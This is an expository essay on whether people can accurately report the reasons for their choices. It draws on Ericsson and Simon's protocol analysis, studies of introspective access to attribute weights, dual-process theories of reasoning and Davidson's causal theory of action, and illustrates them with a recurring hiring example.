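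Reports given immediately after a short task are the next best kind, according to Ericsson and Simon's 1984 book *Protocol Analysis*, because much of the relevant information is still in short-term memory. A person asked "Did you use X as a subgoal?" can say yes without remembering anything, but if she says unprompted that she was first trying to get X, her answer is harder to explain unless she remembers doing so. A general question after many trials, such as "How did you do these tasks?", encourages people to theorise.

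### Does speaking change the thinking?

Thinking aloud would be a poor guide to ordinary thought if speaking changed how people think. Ericsson and Simon predict that Level 1 speech has no effect, Level 2 speech may slow people down, and Level 3 speech may change what they do.

In one experiment they describe, 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 worked in silence. The two groups solved about as many problems, but the people who spoke took about 50% longer. By contrast, having to give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between pegs, led people to find shorter solutions. They also did better on a harder version afterwards.

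*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The average effect of thinking aloud on performance was *r* = −.03, indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than people who worked in silence. All the reporting methods tended to make people slower.

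The benefit of explaining makes it harder to learn how people decide when nobody is asking for reasons. A recruiter who had to justify each judgment as she read might compare the files more carefully than usual, and her reasons would then describe that more careful process.

Although the average is near zero, some researchers have found that speaking hurts performance at recognising faces and solving puzzles that need a sudden insight. Unchanged performance also doesn't show that a protocol is complete. People tend to fall silent when a task gets hard, which may be when a researcher most wants to hear from them. Ericsson and Simon reply that gaps in a protocol don't discredit what it does contain.

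Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, thinks the gaps are much larger than this. He interrupts people with a beep and asks what they were experiencing at that moment, but never why. They often describe images and words occurring together, and may need half an hour to describe one second. If these descriptions are right, no one could speak fast enough to report everything they experience. But a researcher who only wants to know whether the recruiter noticed the familiar employer doesn't need a complete report.

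Ericsson and Simon also cite experiments that compare what people say with what they do. In one analysis of a card-sorting task, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. However, they were announcing a rule and then following it, which is easier than explaining a choice already made.

### Ericsson and Simon's reply to Nisbett and Wilson

Ericsson and Simon accept Nisbett and Wilson's data but object to the questions. They say that people could answer many of them without consulting their memories, and that others were asked too late. Some questions were about information that had never been in memory. For example, students who had read about the messy crib could not remember how the scene would have affected them without it, because they had not read that version.

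Ericsson and Simon also point to a neglected detail of Maier's two-cord experiment. Everyone who described reaching the pendulum solution in more than one step mentioned the hint. The people who did not mention it were those who said the solution had come to them all at once. Ericsson and Simon suggest that the hint passed through those people's short-term memory too briefly to leave anything to report.

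Ericsson and Simon expect poor reports when people are asked "why?" after the event and in general terms, which is how people usually ask in everyday life. Nisbett and Wilson could therefore be right about many of the reasons people give each other, even if people can report their thoughts well under better conditions.

Defenders of this view could also explain away every failure by saying that the person was not attending. Ericsson and Simon admit that they can only speculate about what the participants in Nisbett and Wilson's studies attended to. But their theory makes predictions that could prove false, such as that reports should become sparser with practice. In one experiment, people learned pairs of items using linking words they had studied earlier. Those who practised the pairs for ten extra trials were less likely to report using the links.

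### What a fair test of awareness requires

In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks applied similar standards to research presented as evidence that people are influenced without knowing it. They set out four criteria for a fair test of awareness, and a test of the recruiter could fail any of them.

| Criterion | What it requires | How a test of the recruiter could fail |
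|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Factors that didn't affect the choice, such as a wish to look good, should not affect the report | She denies that list order mattered because admitting it would embarrass her |
| Relevance | The question should be about information she used in choosing | Her colleague asks about list order, when she was comparing each file with the one before |
| Immediacy | The question should come during the choice or as soon as possible afterwards | He asks a week later |
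| Sensitivity | She should have the same cues to memory as when she chose | He asks without showing her the files |

The relevance criterion relies on distinguishing what triggers a decision from its more distant causes. Newell and Shanks imagine someone who orders spinach because she believes it is healthy, but has forgotten that her mother told her so. She can adequately explain her order without mentioning her mother. They defend the shoppers in the stocking study on much the same grounds as *Telling Just What We Know* does, and their defence is also limited because it covers only what people had in mind, which may not be what made the difference to their choice.

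Newell and Shanks reviewed several areas of research, including studies of how well people know the weight they give to different pieces of evidence. Early results suggested that people knew these weights poorly. In a 1972 study of 13 professional stockbrokers, the weights the brokers said they gave to different facts about a stock correlated only .34 with the weights researchers inferred from their judgments.

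Such studies often asked for the weights once, after a long series of judgments, and Newell and Shanks argue that this was a poor way to find out what people knew. People did better when tested in other ways. In one study, family doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs to 130 imaginary patients, each described by 13 facts such as age and cholesterol level. Ten months later, the researchers showed each doctor 12 bar charts of the weights inferred from different doctors' decisions, one of which was the doctor's own, and asked for the three closest to their own weights. The doctors included the right chart 48% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. In another experiment, people rated how much they had relied on each cue after every prediction, and their ratings closely tracked the weights inferred from their predictions.

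One finding is less favourable to self-knowledge. In two studies that also tested recognition, weights inferred from people's judgments almost always predicted their further judgments better than the weights they stated. Newell and Shanks respond that a single rating at the end is bound to be less precise than an estimate from a series of judgments. They may be right, but the stated weights still left out something about how people judged.

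Newell and Shanks find little convincing evidence of unconscious influences in the areas they reviewed. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that the evidence is only as good as the measure of awareness, but say that the review understates the evidence. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) worry that unwary readers will conclude that unconscious influences don't exist. A 2011 experiment designed to meet all four criteria found that people learned to choose well in a gambling game before they could say what they had learned, but it may have had too few participants to be conclusive.

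In their response, Shanks and Newell reject the idea that decisions should count as unconscious until someone proves otherwise. Presuming that decisions are conscious is no safer, because a study that asked its participants a bad question doesn't show whether they were aware. To show awareness, researchers need to compare what people say with a good measure of how they chose.

### One hundred choices per person

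Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough comparison of this kind so far in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, using data from 1,144 people in five online studies. In three studies, 723 people made choices and then reported how they had made them. In the other two, 421 observers tried to work out how someone else had chosen.

Each chooser made 100 choices between two options. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, and in the third they were real movies. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen and nearby traffic. In the movie study, choosers had to watch the trailer of one of the movies they had chosen, so their choices had a small consequence.

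Morris and colleagues then fitted mathematical models to each person's choices. In the standard model, a person gives each attribute a weight, *w*, for how much it matters to her. Each option has a value on each attribute, *a*, usually scaled from 0 to 1. A home of 2,000 square feet, where homes range from 1,000 to 3,000, has a value of 0.5 for size. The total value of option A is

V(A) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

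and the probability that she chooses A over B is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(A) − V(B)))).

The number β measures how consistently she picks the option with the higher total. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best account for her 100 choices.

Some choices involve shortcuts, although earlier researchers often assumed that everyone used this standard model. People may decide on a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute they care about, or note only which option is better on each attribute and not by how much. The standard model and these shortcuts, alone or combined, give six possible methods. Morris and colleagues estimated each person's method and found that only 40% had used the standard one.

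After choosing, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said whether they had used each shortcut. The researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

### A worked example of the observer test

To illustrate the scoring, suppose the recruiter chooses one applicant from each of 100 pairs, with each applicant described by four attributes, and then reports how much weight she gave each attribute. Her colleague sees every pair and every choice, and guesses her weights.

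| Attribute | Weight fitted to her choices | Weight she reports | Weight her colleague guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Test score | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| References | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Distance from the office | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

To find the correlation between two columns, we subtract each column's average, which is 0.25 in all three, from its entries. We then multiply the two columns' remainders row by row, add up the products, and divide by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squared remainders. The result is 0.18 / √(0.21 × 0.17), or about 0.95, for the recruiter and 0.05 / √(0.21 × 0.03), or about 0.63, for her colleague.

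Her score of 0.95 shows that her report was accurate, but she could have inferred her weights from her choices, as her colleague tried to do. The evidence for privileged access is the gap between her score and her colleague's 0.63.

A gap between two people could easily be luck, especially with only four attributes, so Morris and colleagues compared hundreds of choosers and observers.

### What the choosers knew

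| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosers | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Mean correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Mean correlation for observers | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |
| Choosers entirely right about their method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

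These correlations are high compared with the stockbrokers' 0.34. When Morris and colleagues described their home-rental task to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted an average correlation of only 0.44. Three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. The senior faculty in the group were the least accurate, predicting 0.32 on average.

People were less accurate about their method of choosing. They did better than guessing, which would have been right about 17% of the time, but in every study more than half got at least one of the three shortcuts wrong. Some of these apparent mistakes may have come from the fitting, which identified the right shortcuts only 80% to 90% of the time in tests with simulated choosers. The decision scientists predicted this result almost exactly, at 36% for the home-rental studies. People seem to know what mattered to them better than they know how they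 combined those factors. A recruiter might correctly say that experience counted most, but wrongly think that she had weighed it against everything else.

The observers had a better chance of being right than those in Nisbett and Wilson's job-application study, who had only a one-line description. Each observer saw all 100 of one person's choices, had to click on the option that person had chosen, and earned more money for a more accurate report, while the choosers earned nothing extra for accuracy. For homes, the choosers' reports still explained twice as much of the variation in fitted weights as the observers' reports did, and for movies they explained five times as much. Choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely than observers to be entirely right about the method, but the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

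This result contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people know no more about their choices than an observer does. But observers still scored 0.63 for homes, so people could have achieved much of their accuracy without introspection.

### Other ways to beat an observer

A chooser might also identify her weights more accurately than an observer because she knows more about herself in general. Someone from Manhattan may know that she has always put up with small apartments for a good location, and report a low weight for size without any access to how she made these choices. If such self-knowledge explained the chooser's advantage, observers from similar backgrounds should have guessed her weights more accurately, and people with more experience of renting homes should have reported their own more accurately. Morris and colleagues found neither pattern, though they acknowledge that this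 doesn't rule the explanation out.

The test also depends on how good the observers are. The fitted weights came entirely from choices that the observers saw, so an observer who could do the same calculations would have scored a perfect 1. The choosers knew more than ordinary people could work out by watching, but this doesn't show that they knew anything no observer could work out.

Morris and colleagues suggest a more demanding experiment using subtle visual cues, which can change how people weigh attributes in ways that would be hard to predict. If people could accurately report how such a cue had changed their choices, their success would be difficult to explain without introspection.

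### Limits of the evidence

About half the participants in the home-rental studies had an easy reporting task, because they used a single attribute and could score a perfect correlation just by naming it. Excluding them lowers the average correlation only slightly, as the table shows. The average also remains high when the researchers count only the attributes people said they had given some weight, so people were not scoring well just by knowing what they had ignored.

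A more serious concern is that participants saw all nine attributes in a table for every choice, and the questions afterwards named them again. Outside the laboratory, a person looking for a home has to notice for herself that the street is noisy, and the noise may put her off without her consciously considering it. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that influences may be harder to report when nobody spells them out. They also warn that people may be unwilling to notice or admit a social bias, which is a worry in hiring.

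Individual accuracy varied widely around the averages, from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the tests and questionnaires participants took predicted who would be accurate, including scales on which they rated their own self-insight. A recruiter's confidence in her self-insight is therefore little reason to believe her account of a choice. The researchers also excluded about a fifth of the choosers they recruited, for reasons such as inattention, failing comprehension questions or giving incoherent answers about which attribute values they preferred, so less careful people might do worse than those who remained.

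Even a perfectly accurate set of weights is only a partial account of a choice. It leaves out what the person looked at first, whether she changed her mind, and why size mattered so much to her. It also summarises 100 choices, and can be accurate as a summary even if she made some of them in other ways.

### Why both sets of results can be true

Morris and colleagues asked people about considerations on the screen that they had good reason to weigh as they chose. Nisbett and Wilson often asked about influences that nobody would treat as a consideration, such as a word memorised a few minutes earlier. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that people can report the first kind of influence accurately but not the second, because they attend to the size of a home when they choose one but do not attend to how memorising "ocean" and "moon" affects their choice of detergent.

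As Hurlburt points out, Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people might report their thinking accurately if researchers interrupted them in the middle of it, coached them, or alerted them to pay careful attention to it. Morris and colleagues alerted their participants in this way.

Morris and colleagues also did not test whether people notice the influences that Nisbett and Wilson's participants missed. Their models include a weight for each attribute but not for an option's position on the screen. They put the two homes in random order and excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. A participant could still have slightly favoured the left-hand home throughout without being aware of it, and reported her attribute weights almost perfectly.

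Such influences matter most when the options are close. If two options have the same total value, V(A) − V(B) is zero and the formula gives each a probability of one half, whatever the weights are. The recruiter's two applicants were equally qualified on balance. If her weights gave them equal totals, she could know those weights perfectly and still not know why she picked the applicant at the top of the list. She could be right that she usually cares most about experience when hiring, but "more relevant experience" would still be a poor explanation of this choice.

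## The view that several processes produce one choice

*Dual-process theories* challenge the assumption that a single process produces each choice. They divide thinking into fast, autonomous processes and slower ones that use *working memory*, roughly the short-term memory that Ericsson and Simon described. If both kinds contribute to a choice, a stated reason can be right about one and leave out the other.

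### A puzzle about four cards

The theory grew out of the *selection task*, a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to turn over only the cards needed to test the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other.

The right answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. Turning over the 3 is pointless, since the rule allows any letter behind it. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) reports that around 10% of people choose A and 7. Most people choose A alone or A and 3, the cards the rule mentions. Psychologists call this tendency *matching bias*.

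Now suppose the rule is that a card with an A on one side does *not* have a 3 on the other. An A paired with a 3 would break this rule, so the right cards to turn over are A and 3, and people who simply pick the cards named in the rule will get it right.

In *Dual Processes in Reasoning?* (1975), Wason and Jonathan Evans gave people both versions and asked them to explain their choices. People tended to choose A and 3 in both. For the rule with "not", they gave a good reason, that a 3 behind the A would prove the rule false. For the original rule, they said that a 3 behind the A would prove it true. If they had really been looking for cards that could break the rule, they should have picked the 7 in the original version. Wason and Evans concluded that people chose the cards through one kind of process and came up with the reasons through another.

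It is also possible that the word "not" drew people's attention to the forbidden pair, so they looked for it in one version but not the other. But later experimenters found that people match more when they have to hurry or remember something else at the same time, which suggests that matching takes little thought.

In *Rationalization in a Reasoning Task* (1976), Evans and Wason later gave different groups different answers to the card puzzle, told each group that its answer was correct, and asked people to explain why. Only one answer was right, but people confidently justified whichever one they received. As with choice blindness, they were defending answers they hadn't chosen, so the experiment doesn't show that people misreport how they choose.

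### Two kinds of thinking

Evans and Stanovich call the two kinds of process Type 1 and Type 2. Type 1 processes are autonomous, meaning they run whenever triggered and make little demand on working memory. They include some emotional reactions and habits that have become automatic through practice. Type 2 processes depend on working memory and let people suppose something without believing it, such as that there is a D behind the 3, and work out what would follow. Many writers also describe Type 1 thinking as unconscious and error-prone, and Type 2 thinking as conscious and logical. Evans and Stanovich regard these as common features at most, because a fast answer can be right and slow thinking can be biased.

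In 1983 Evans and two colleagues asked people whether the conclusions of short arguments followed from their premises. One invalid argument was that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The table gives the percentage of people who accepted each kind of argument as valid.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
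| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Only validity should have mattered, but believability mattered too. These averages don't show that both influences affected the same person, since some people may have relied on logic and others on belief. They also don't show that the influences were different in kind.

Evans and Stanovich rely more on the finding that people judge more by belief and less by logic when they answer under time pressure or while remembering something else. If these conditions merely made the task harder, people would presumably guess more often, and the effects of both belief and logic would shrink.

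### Override or competition

In *Dual Process Theories of Thinking and Reasoning*, Evans divides dual-process theories into those in which a fast answer stands unless slower thinking changes it and those in which fast and slow thinking run in parallel.

Evans and Stanovich prefer the first arrangement, which they call *default-interventionist*. If the recruiter chose this way, the familiar employer would immediately make one applicant seem better when she read the files. She would keep that answer unless something made her think again, such as a feeling that it might be wrong. She might then compare the applicants' experience and change her mind, or simply look for arguments in favour of her first answer.

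If she gave the choice no further thought, she came up with the reason "more relevant experience" after choosing. If comparing the applicants' experience made her switch to the other applicant, experience was an operative reason, and she could probably report the comparison because its steps passed through working memory. Her reason is harder to assess if she made the comparison and kept her first answer. She could truthfully say that she had compared the applicants' experience before announcing her choice, but the comparison may have changed nothing. It could still have served as a check if she would have changed her mind on finding that the applicant she first chose had hardly any experience.

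On a *parallel-competitive* theory, such as the one Steven Sloman proposed in 1996, both processes start when she opens the files. Her liking for the employer inclines her towards one applicant while she is still working through the applicants' experience. If the two processes favour different applicants, she has to resolve the conflict before choosing. If they favour the same one, she chooses that applicant, and her choice can have two sources. The reason "more relevant experience" is then true but incomplete.

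Evans and Stanovich object that in a parallel theory "the fast horse must wait for the slow horse". If people always waited for slow thinking to finish, they would lose the benefit of thinking fast. Working memory is also too limited to use on every choice.

De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, makes similar objections to parallel theories but also finds a flaw in default-interventionist theories. Many of these assume that slow thinking starts when its answer conflicts with the fast one. But if only slow thinking can produce that answer, it must start before the conflict can be detected, so the conflict can't be what starts it.

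### Right answers that come first

Default-interventionist theories have usually implied that people who solve a trick problem start with the wrong answer and then correct it. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. On the usual account, people who say 5 cents thought of 10 cents first and then realised their mistake.

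In 2011 Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced a way to test such claims. They asked people for the first answer that came to mind and how right it felt, then gave them as long as they liked to reconsider. People who felt surer of their first answer spent less time rethinking it and were less likely to change it. *Instinct vs Reason*, a conference abstract, calls this confidence the Feeling of Rightness and proposes that it controls whether people think further.

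When 104 people did a version of the card task in this way, judging one card at a time, they chose the cards named in the rule faster than they gave other answers, felt surer about those choices and spent less time rethinking them. On some other tasks, confidence has been unrelated to accuracy. The recruiter's certainty is therefore poor evidence that she thought her choice through, and it may have kept her from doing so.

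Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, used the two-response method to find out when correct answers first appear. To limit slow thinking before the first answer, De Neys and his colleagues combine a tight deadline with a second task that occupies working memory. According to The Psychologist, a British psychology magazine, people were wrong both times on about half of the trials, corrected a wrong first answer on only about 10%, and were right from the start on about 30%. So roughly three-quarters of the correct final answers had been correct at the first stage.

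Bago and De Neys found that people gave their correct first answers quickly and with high confidence, though some of these answers could have been lucky guesses. Thompson et al. (2018) also cite work in which people gave answers consistent with logic and probability under a very challenging deadline. Slow thinking still helps, since restricting it lowered accuracy from 62% to 52% in a large study of common reasoning biases cited by De Neys.

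No experiment can completely exclude slow thinking, because the theory doesn't specify how many seconds such thinking needs. De Neys concedes this, but adds that tighter deadlines and harder memory tasks have typically left the results unchanged.

These results complicate an argument that Evans and Stanovich make from people's explanations. They say that most people who answer correctly can explain the reasoning that led to their answer, whereas they know of no one who has explained a wrong answer by citing matching bias or belief bias. But correct reasons can also be post-hoc rationalizations. Someone who thinks of "5 cents" at once and then explains the algebra has shown that the answer is right without showing that algebra produced it.

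A person may also have learned a principle so well that she no longer needs to think about it. In *Debiasing System 1*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022) gave people short training in the logic behind problems of this kind. Performance improved, even in the answers people gave under time pressure. Someone with this training could truthfully say that she gave her answer because of the principle, even if she didn't consider it this time. An experienced recruiter might similarly have learned to respond to relevant experience without deliberately comparing candidates.

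### Competing intuitions

To explain the early right answers, De Neys proposes that fast thinking can produce both the tempting answer and the correct one. Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, which depends largely on practice. If we call the strengths I₁ and I₂, a person's uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

and she starts to think slowly when U rises above some threshold, *d*. No slow thinking is needed to detect the conflict, because both answers are already available.

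Suppose the recruiter's intuition favouring the first applicant has a strength of 0.8, her intuition favouring the second has a strength of 0.3, and her uncertainty threshold is 0.7. Her uncertainty is 0.5, so she chooses the first applicant immediately. If the strengths are 0.8 and 0.6, her uncertainty is 0.8 and she starts to deliberate. Deliberation changes the strengths, and she stops when her uncertainty falls below 0.7.

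De Neys, like Evans and Wason, thinks that people sometimes use slow thinking to justify an answer they already favour. In his theory, the search for a justification can affect the choice. If the recruiter looks for an argument for the first applicant and finds none, the first intuition may weaken from 0.8 to 0.6. Her uncertainty then rises to 1, and she keeps thinking and may choose the other applicant. If she does find an argument, it may keep her from changing her mind. A reason someone finds while defending her first inclination can therefore be an operative reason.

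De Neys offers the formula as one possible way to represent uncertainty, and the numbers in this example are invented. Some evidence supports the competition the formula describes. People who give the tempting answer tend to be slower and less confident when it conflicts with the correct answer than when the two agree. This happens even when experimenters restrict slow thinking, though some studies have not found the effect.

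### Are there really two kinds?

Critics have long doubted that thinking divides into two types. In 2009 Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued that such theories are conceptually unclear and rest on questionable methods and insufficient evidence. They also objected that the features said to distinguish the two types don't reliably occur together. David Melnikoff and John Bargh made the same objection in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), calling the division a convenient myth. For example, an experienced driver may change gear effortlessly, which should make the action Type 1, but also intentionally, which should make it Type 2.

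Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuition and deliberation both follow rules, so one theory can cover both. They also pointed out that six two-way distinctions, such as fast or slow, give 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. If the features always went together, only two of those combinations would occur.

Evans and Stanovich reply that no theorist they know of makes such a strong claim, and that the two types need to differ consistently in only one feature. In their view, that feature is whether a process requires working memory. They add that two processes can both follow rules and still depend on different mechanisms. They also cite brain-imaging studies in which different areas were active when answers followed logic than when they followed belief. Another finding they cite is that people of higher cognitive ability suppress belief bias only if told to reason logically.

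This is a reasonable defence of a narrow version of the theory, but it makes the theory less informative about reasons. Evans and Stanovich now avoid the popular labels "System 1" and "System 2", partly because Type 1 processing comes from many different systems. Someone who learns only that a Type 1 process produced the recruiter's choice still doesn't know whether liking, habit or years of practice at reading files influenced the recruiter.

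A choice can have several sources even if the critics are right. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer describe belief bias as a conflict between rules, so they accept that more than one influence can act on a judgment. De Neys says his argument applies equally well whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree.

### When either process would have been enough

De Neys describes a problem in which people try to draw a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, of which 11 are red. The large tray has both more red marbles and a higher proportion of them. Someone who picks the large tray and says it has better odds has given a good reason, but she might have picked it even without considering the odds, because she saw so many red marbles.

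Philosophers call an outcome *overdetermined* when it has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose the recruiter's liking for a familiar employer favours an applicant with probability 0.8, and her comparison of the applicants' experience favours him with probability 0.7. If the two processes are independent and either is enough to settle her choice, she rejects him only when neither favours him, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. She therefore chooses him 94% of the time.

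| What favoured the applicant | Probability | Share of the times she chose him |
|---|---|---|
| Both liking and experience | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 59.6% |
| Liking only | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 25.5% |
| Experience only | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 14.9% |

In about 60% of the cases in which she chose him, removing either process alone would not have changed her choice, but removing both would have. If we test the two considerations one at a time, neither counts as an operative reason in these cases.

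Suppose she gives "more relevant experience" as her reason every time she chooses the applicant. Her comparison favoured him in 74.5% of those cases (0.70 / 0.94), so it usually did support her choice. But she would have chosen differently without it in only 14.9% of them.

Experimenters could also be misled. If they hid the employers' names and so removed the effect of liking, she would choose the applicant 70% of the time instead of 94%. From that drop of 24 percentage points, they might conclude that liking played a part in about a quarter of the cases where she chose him, when it favoured him in 85% of them (0.80 / 0.94). If the other process had always favoured him, hiding the names would have had no effect. So people who report an influence that an experiment doesn't detect may not have invented it.

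These figures assume that the two processes are independent and that either is enough to produce the decision. If liking the employer makes the applicant's experience look more relevant, hiding the name may weaken both processes. If the recruiter had needed both to reach a decision, each would have made a difference, and she could correctly cite either as part of her reason. A single process can also involve several considerations, as when someone choosing a home weighs its size against its kitchen.

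People may be especially unlikely to examine a choice that several processes would each have produced alone. In De Neys's theory, two strong intuitions that favour the same answer don't compete, so uncertainty stays low. The recruiter would then choose without deliberating, and would have no deliberation to remember when her colleague asked why.

### One hidden process, several processes, or no single reason

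People who doubt stated reasons often mix up three claims. One is that a single process produced the choice but the chooser can't see it. Another is that several processes contributed to the choice. The most radical is that there is no fact about which process was "the" reason.

If a single hidden process produces a choice, any reason that refers to something else is wrong, and a researcher with good enough methods could find the right reason. The card task gives some support to the idea of a single process, because matching seems to explain many people's choices even though they justify them by appealing to logic. But a process can be hidden without being the only one involved. Someone who matches may also have thought, mistakenly, that finding a 3 behind the A would help to prove the rule.

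The claim that several processes contribute to one choice has the best support. Time pressure and memory tasks change how much people rely on belief rather than logic, and people who give the tempting answer often show signs that the correct answer affected them too. However, most of this evidence comes from puzzles that researchers designed to set a tempting answer against a correct one. It is much weaker evidence about everyday choices such as hiring, and it does not show how often two processes would each have produced the same choice alone.

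None of the experiments described here shows that there is no fact about which process was the reason. In 40% of the recruiter's choices in the example, only one process favoured the applicant, so that process was responsible. In the other 60%, both processes favoured him and either would have been enough, which is also a definite fact. Asking which one was really the reason has no single answer in those cases only because the question assumes that a single process produced the choice.

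Timing might still show that only one process produced the choice. If the recruiter chose an applicant because she liked him, before she had finished comparing the applicants' experience, then liking produced the choice, even though the comparison would have led her to the same applicant a minute later. The philosopher Donald Davidson also held that someone who has two reasons for an action may act on only one of them.

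If nothing singles out one process, the recruiter's most accurate answer would be that the experience and the familiar employer would each have been enough on their own. "More relevant experience" would be true but incomplete, and it would mislead her colleague if he concluded that she would have rejected the applicant without that experience.

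## The view that a stated reason is true only if it caused the action

Suppose the recruiter chooses the first applicant. She believes that he has more relevant experience and that he could start next week, and she wants both in a new colleague. Either consideration would help justify her choice, but she may have acted on only one. If the start date played no part, "he can start next week" would be a false account of why she chose him, even though it was a good reason that she had.

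*Causalism* is the view that the reason someone acted on is the one that caused the action. The best-known argument for it is in Davidson's 1963 paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Many philosophers at the time believed that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, Davidson did the most to overturn that consensus, and people now often regard causalism as obviously true.

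### Having a reason and acting on it

Davidson calls any explanation that gives someone's reason for an action a "rationalization", without implying that the reason was made up afterwards. Such an explanation relies on a *primary reason*, which consists of a *pro attitude* (a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind) and a belief that the action is of that kind. Moral principles, tastes and whims all count as pro attitudes. Someone can have a pro attitude towards an action without ever thinking it worth doing, as in Davidson's example of a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint.

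People usually mention only the belief or the preference behind an action, because the other is obvious. When the recruiter says "more relevant experience", she states her belief about the applicant, and her colleague can infer that she prefers experienced staff. The belief can explain the action even if it is false. If a man steps on your toes because he thinks you stepped on his, his belief explains what he did even if someone else stepped on his. Likewise, the recruiter could be right about why she chose the applicant even if she was wrong about his experience.

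A reason also explains an action only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. He counts this as one action with four descriptions. His desire to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler. The applicant's experience might likewise explain why the recruiter picked them, but not why she picked the name at the top of the list, even though both describe the same choice.

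Davidson holds that a primary reason for an action under a given description must consist of a pro attitude towards actions with a certain property and a belief that the action, under that description, has that property.

A person can have a reason for an action without acting for that reason. A man might want to lose weight and think exercise would do it, but go running only to keep a friend company. It would then be false to say that he exercised because he wanted to lose weight. Davidson therefore adds a second condition for an explanation, that the primary reason (here, the man's desire and belief together) caused the action.

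Showing that a reason justifies an action doesn't show that the person acted for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity counts in favour of it, whatever her motives. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce it to benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she knows about both effects and wants both, listing the tax's merits won't show which effect motivated her.

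Davidson's argument requires only that the recruiter could have acted on one of her reasons without the other. She may have acted on both. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* summarises the argument as the claim that we have many reasons for what we do but act on only one, which is a stronger claim than Davidson needs.

### The case for keeping reasons and causes apart

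Ludwig Wittgenstein, who inspired most of Davidson's opponents, held that reasons and causes were "two different orders of things", which gives *Two Orders of Things* (2017) its title. In a passage quoted by the philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2005), he wrote that a claim about the cause of an action is a hypothesis, supported by observing that such actions regularly follow certain conditions. In his view, people don't need such observations to know their own reasons, so "the statement of your reason is not a hypothesis".

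Wittgenstein also told his students that experiments can discover causes but not reasons. If he was right, the stocking study could show that position affected what shoppers chose, but it could not contradict the reasons they gave.

Elizabeth Anscombe drew a similar distinction in *Intention* (1957). She described intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense of a request for the person's reason. She also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves.

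A. I. Melden added the *logical-connection argument*, which starts from the premise that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect. We can describe a spark without mentioning the fire it starts, and we learn only from experience that sparks start fires. But we can hardly say what it is to want to turn on a light without mentioning turning on a light. Melden concluded that the want can't cause the action because the two are not logically distinct.

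Melden and Tanney argue that a reason can explain an action without causing it. In Melden's example, a driver raises his arm before a turn. We understand what he is doing once we know that he is signalling, and we know that from the road, the turn and the rules for drivers. Tanney (2009), in *Reasons as non-causal, context-placing explanations*, holds that a reason explains an action by placing it in a context that makes it intelligible. Someone who asks why a chess player gave up her queen may need only to see that the sacrifice forces checkmate in two moves.

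### Davidson's replies

Davidson answers the logical-connection argument by separating events from descriptions of them. Logical connections hold between descriptions, but events cause one another however we describe them. If *A* caused *B*, we can call *A* "the cause of *B*". The sentence "the cause of *B* caused *B*" is then true by logic alone, but *A* still caused *B*. Similarly, heat can cause an injury even though calling the injury a burn already implies that cause.

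He also denies that wants are connected to actions as closely as the argument suggests. If being soluble just means dissolving in water, "it dissolved because it was soluble" explains very little. Wanting something is different because it also shows in a person's feelings and other actions. An opponent might reply that a want that never led anyone to act would hardly count as a want, but this point about wants in general leaves open whether a particular want caused a particular action.

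Davidson grants that people usually know their reasons without needing evidence, but he thinks they can be wrong. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner could easily be mistaken about which motive made him do it, particularly when one is more flattering than the other.

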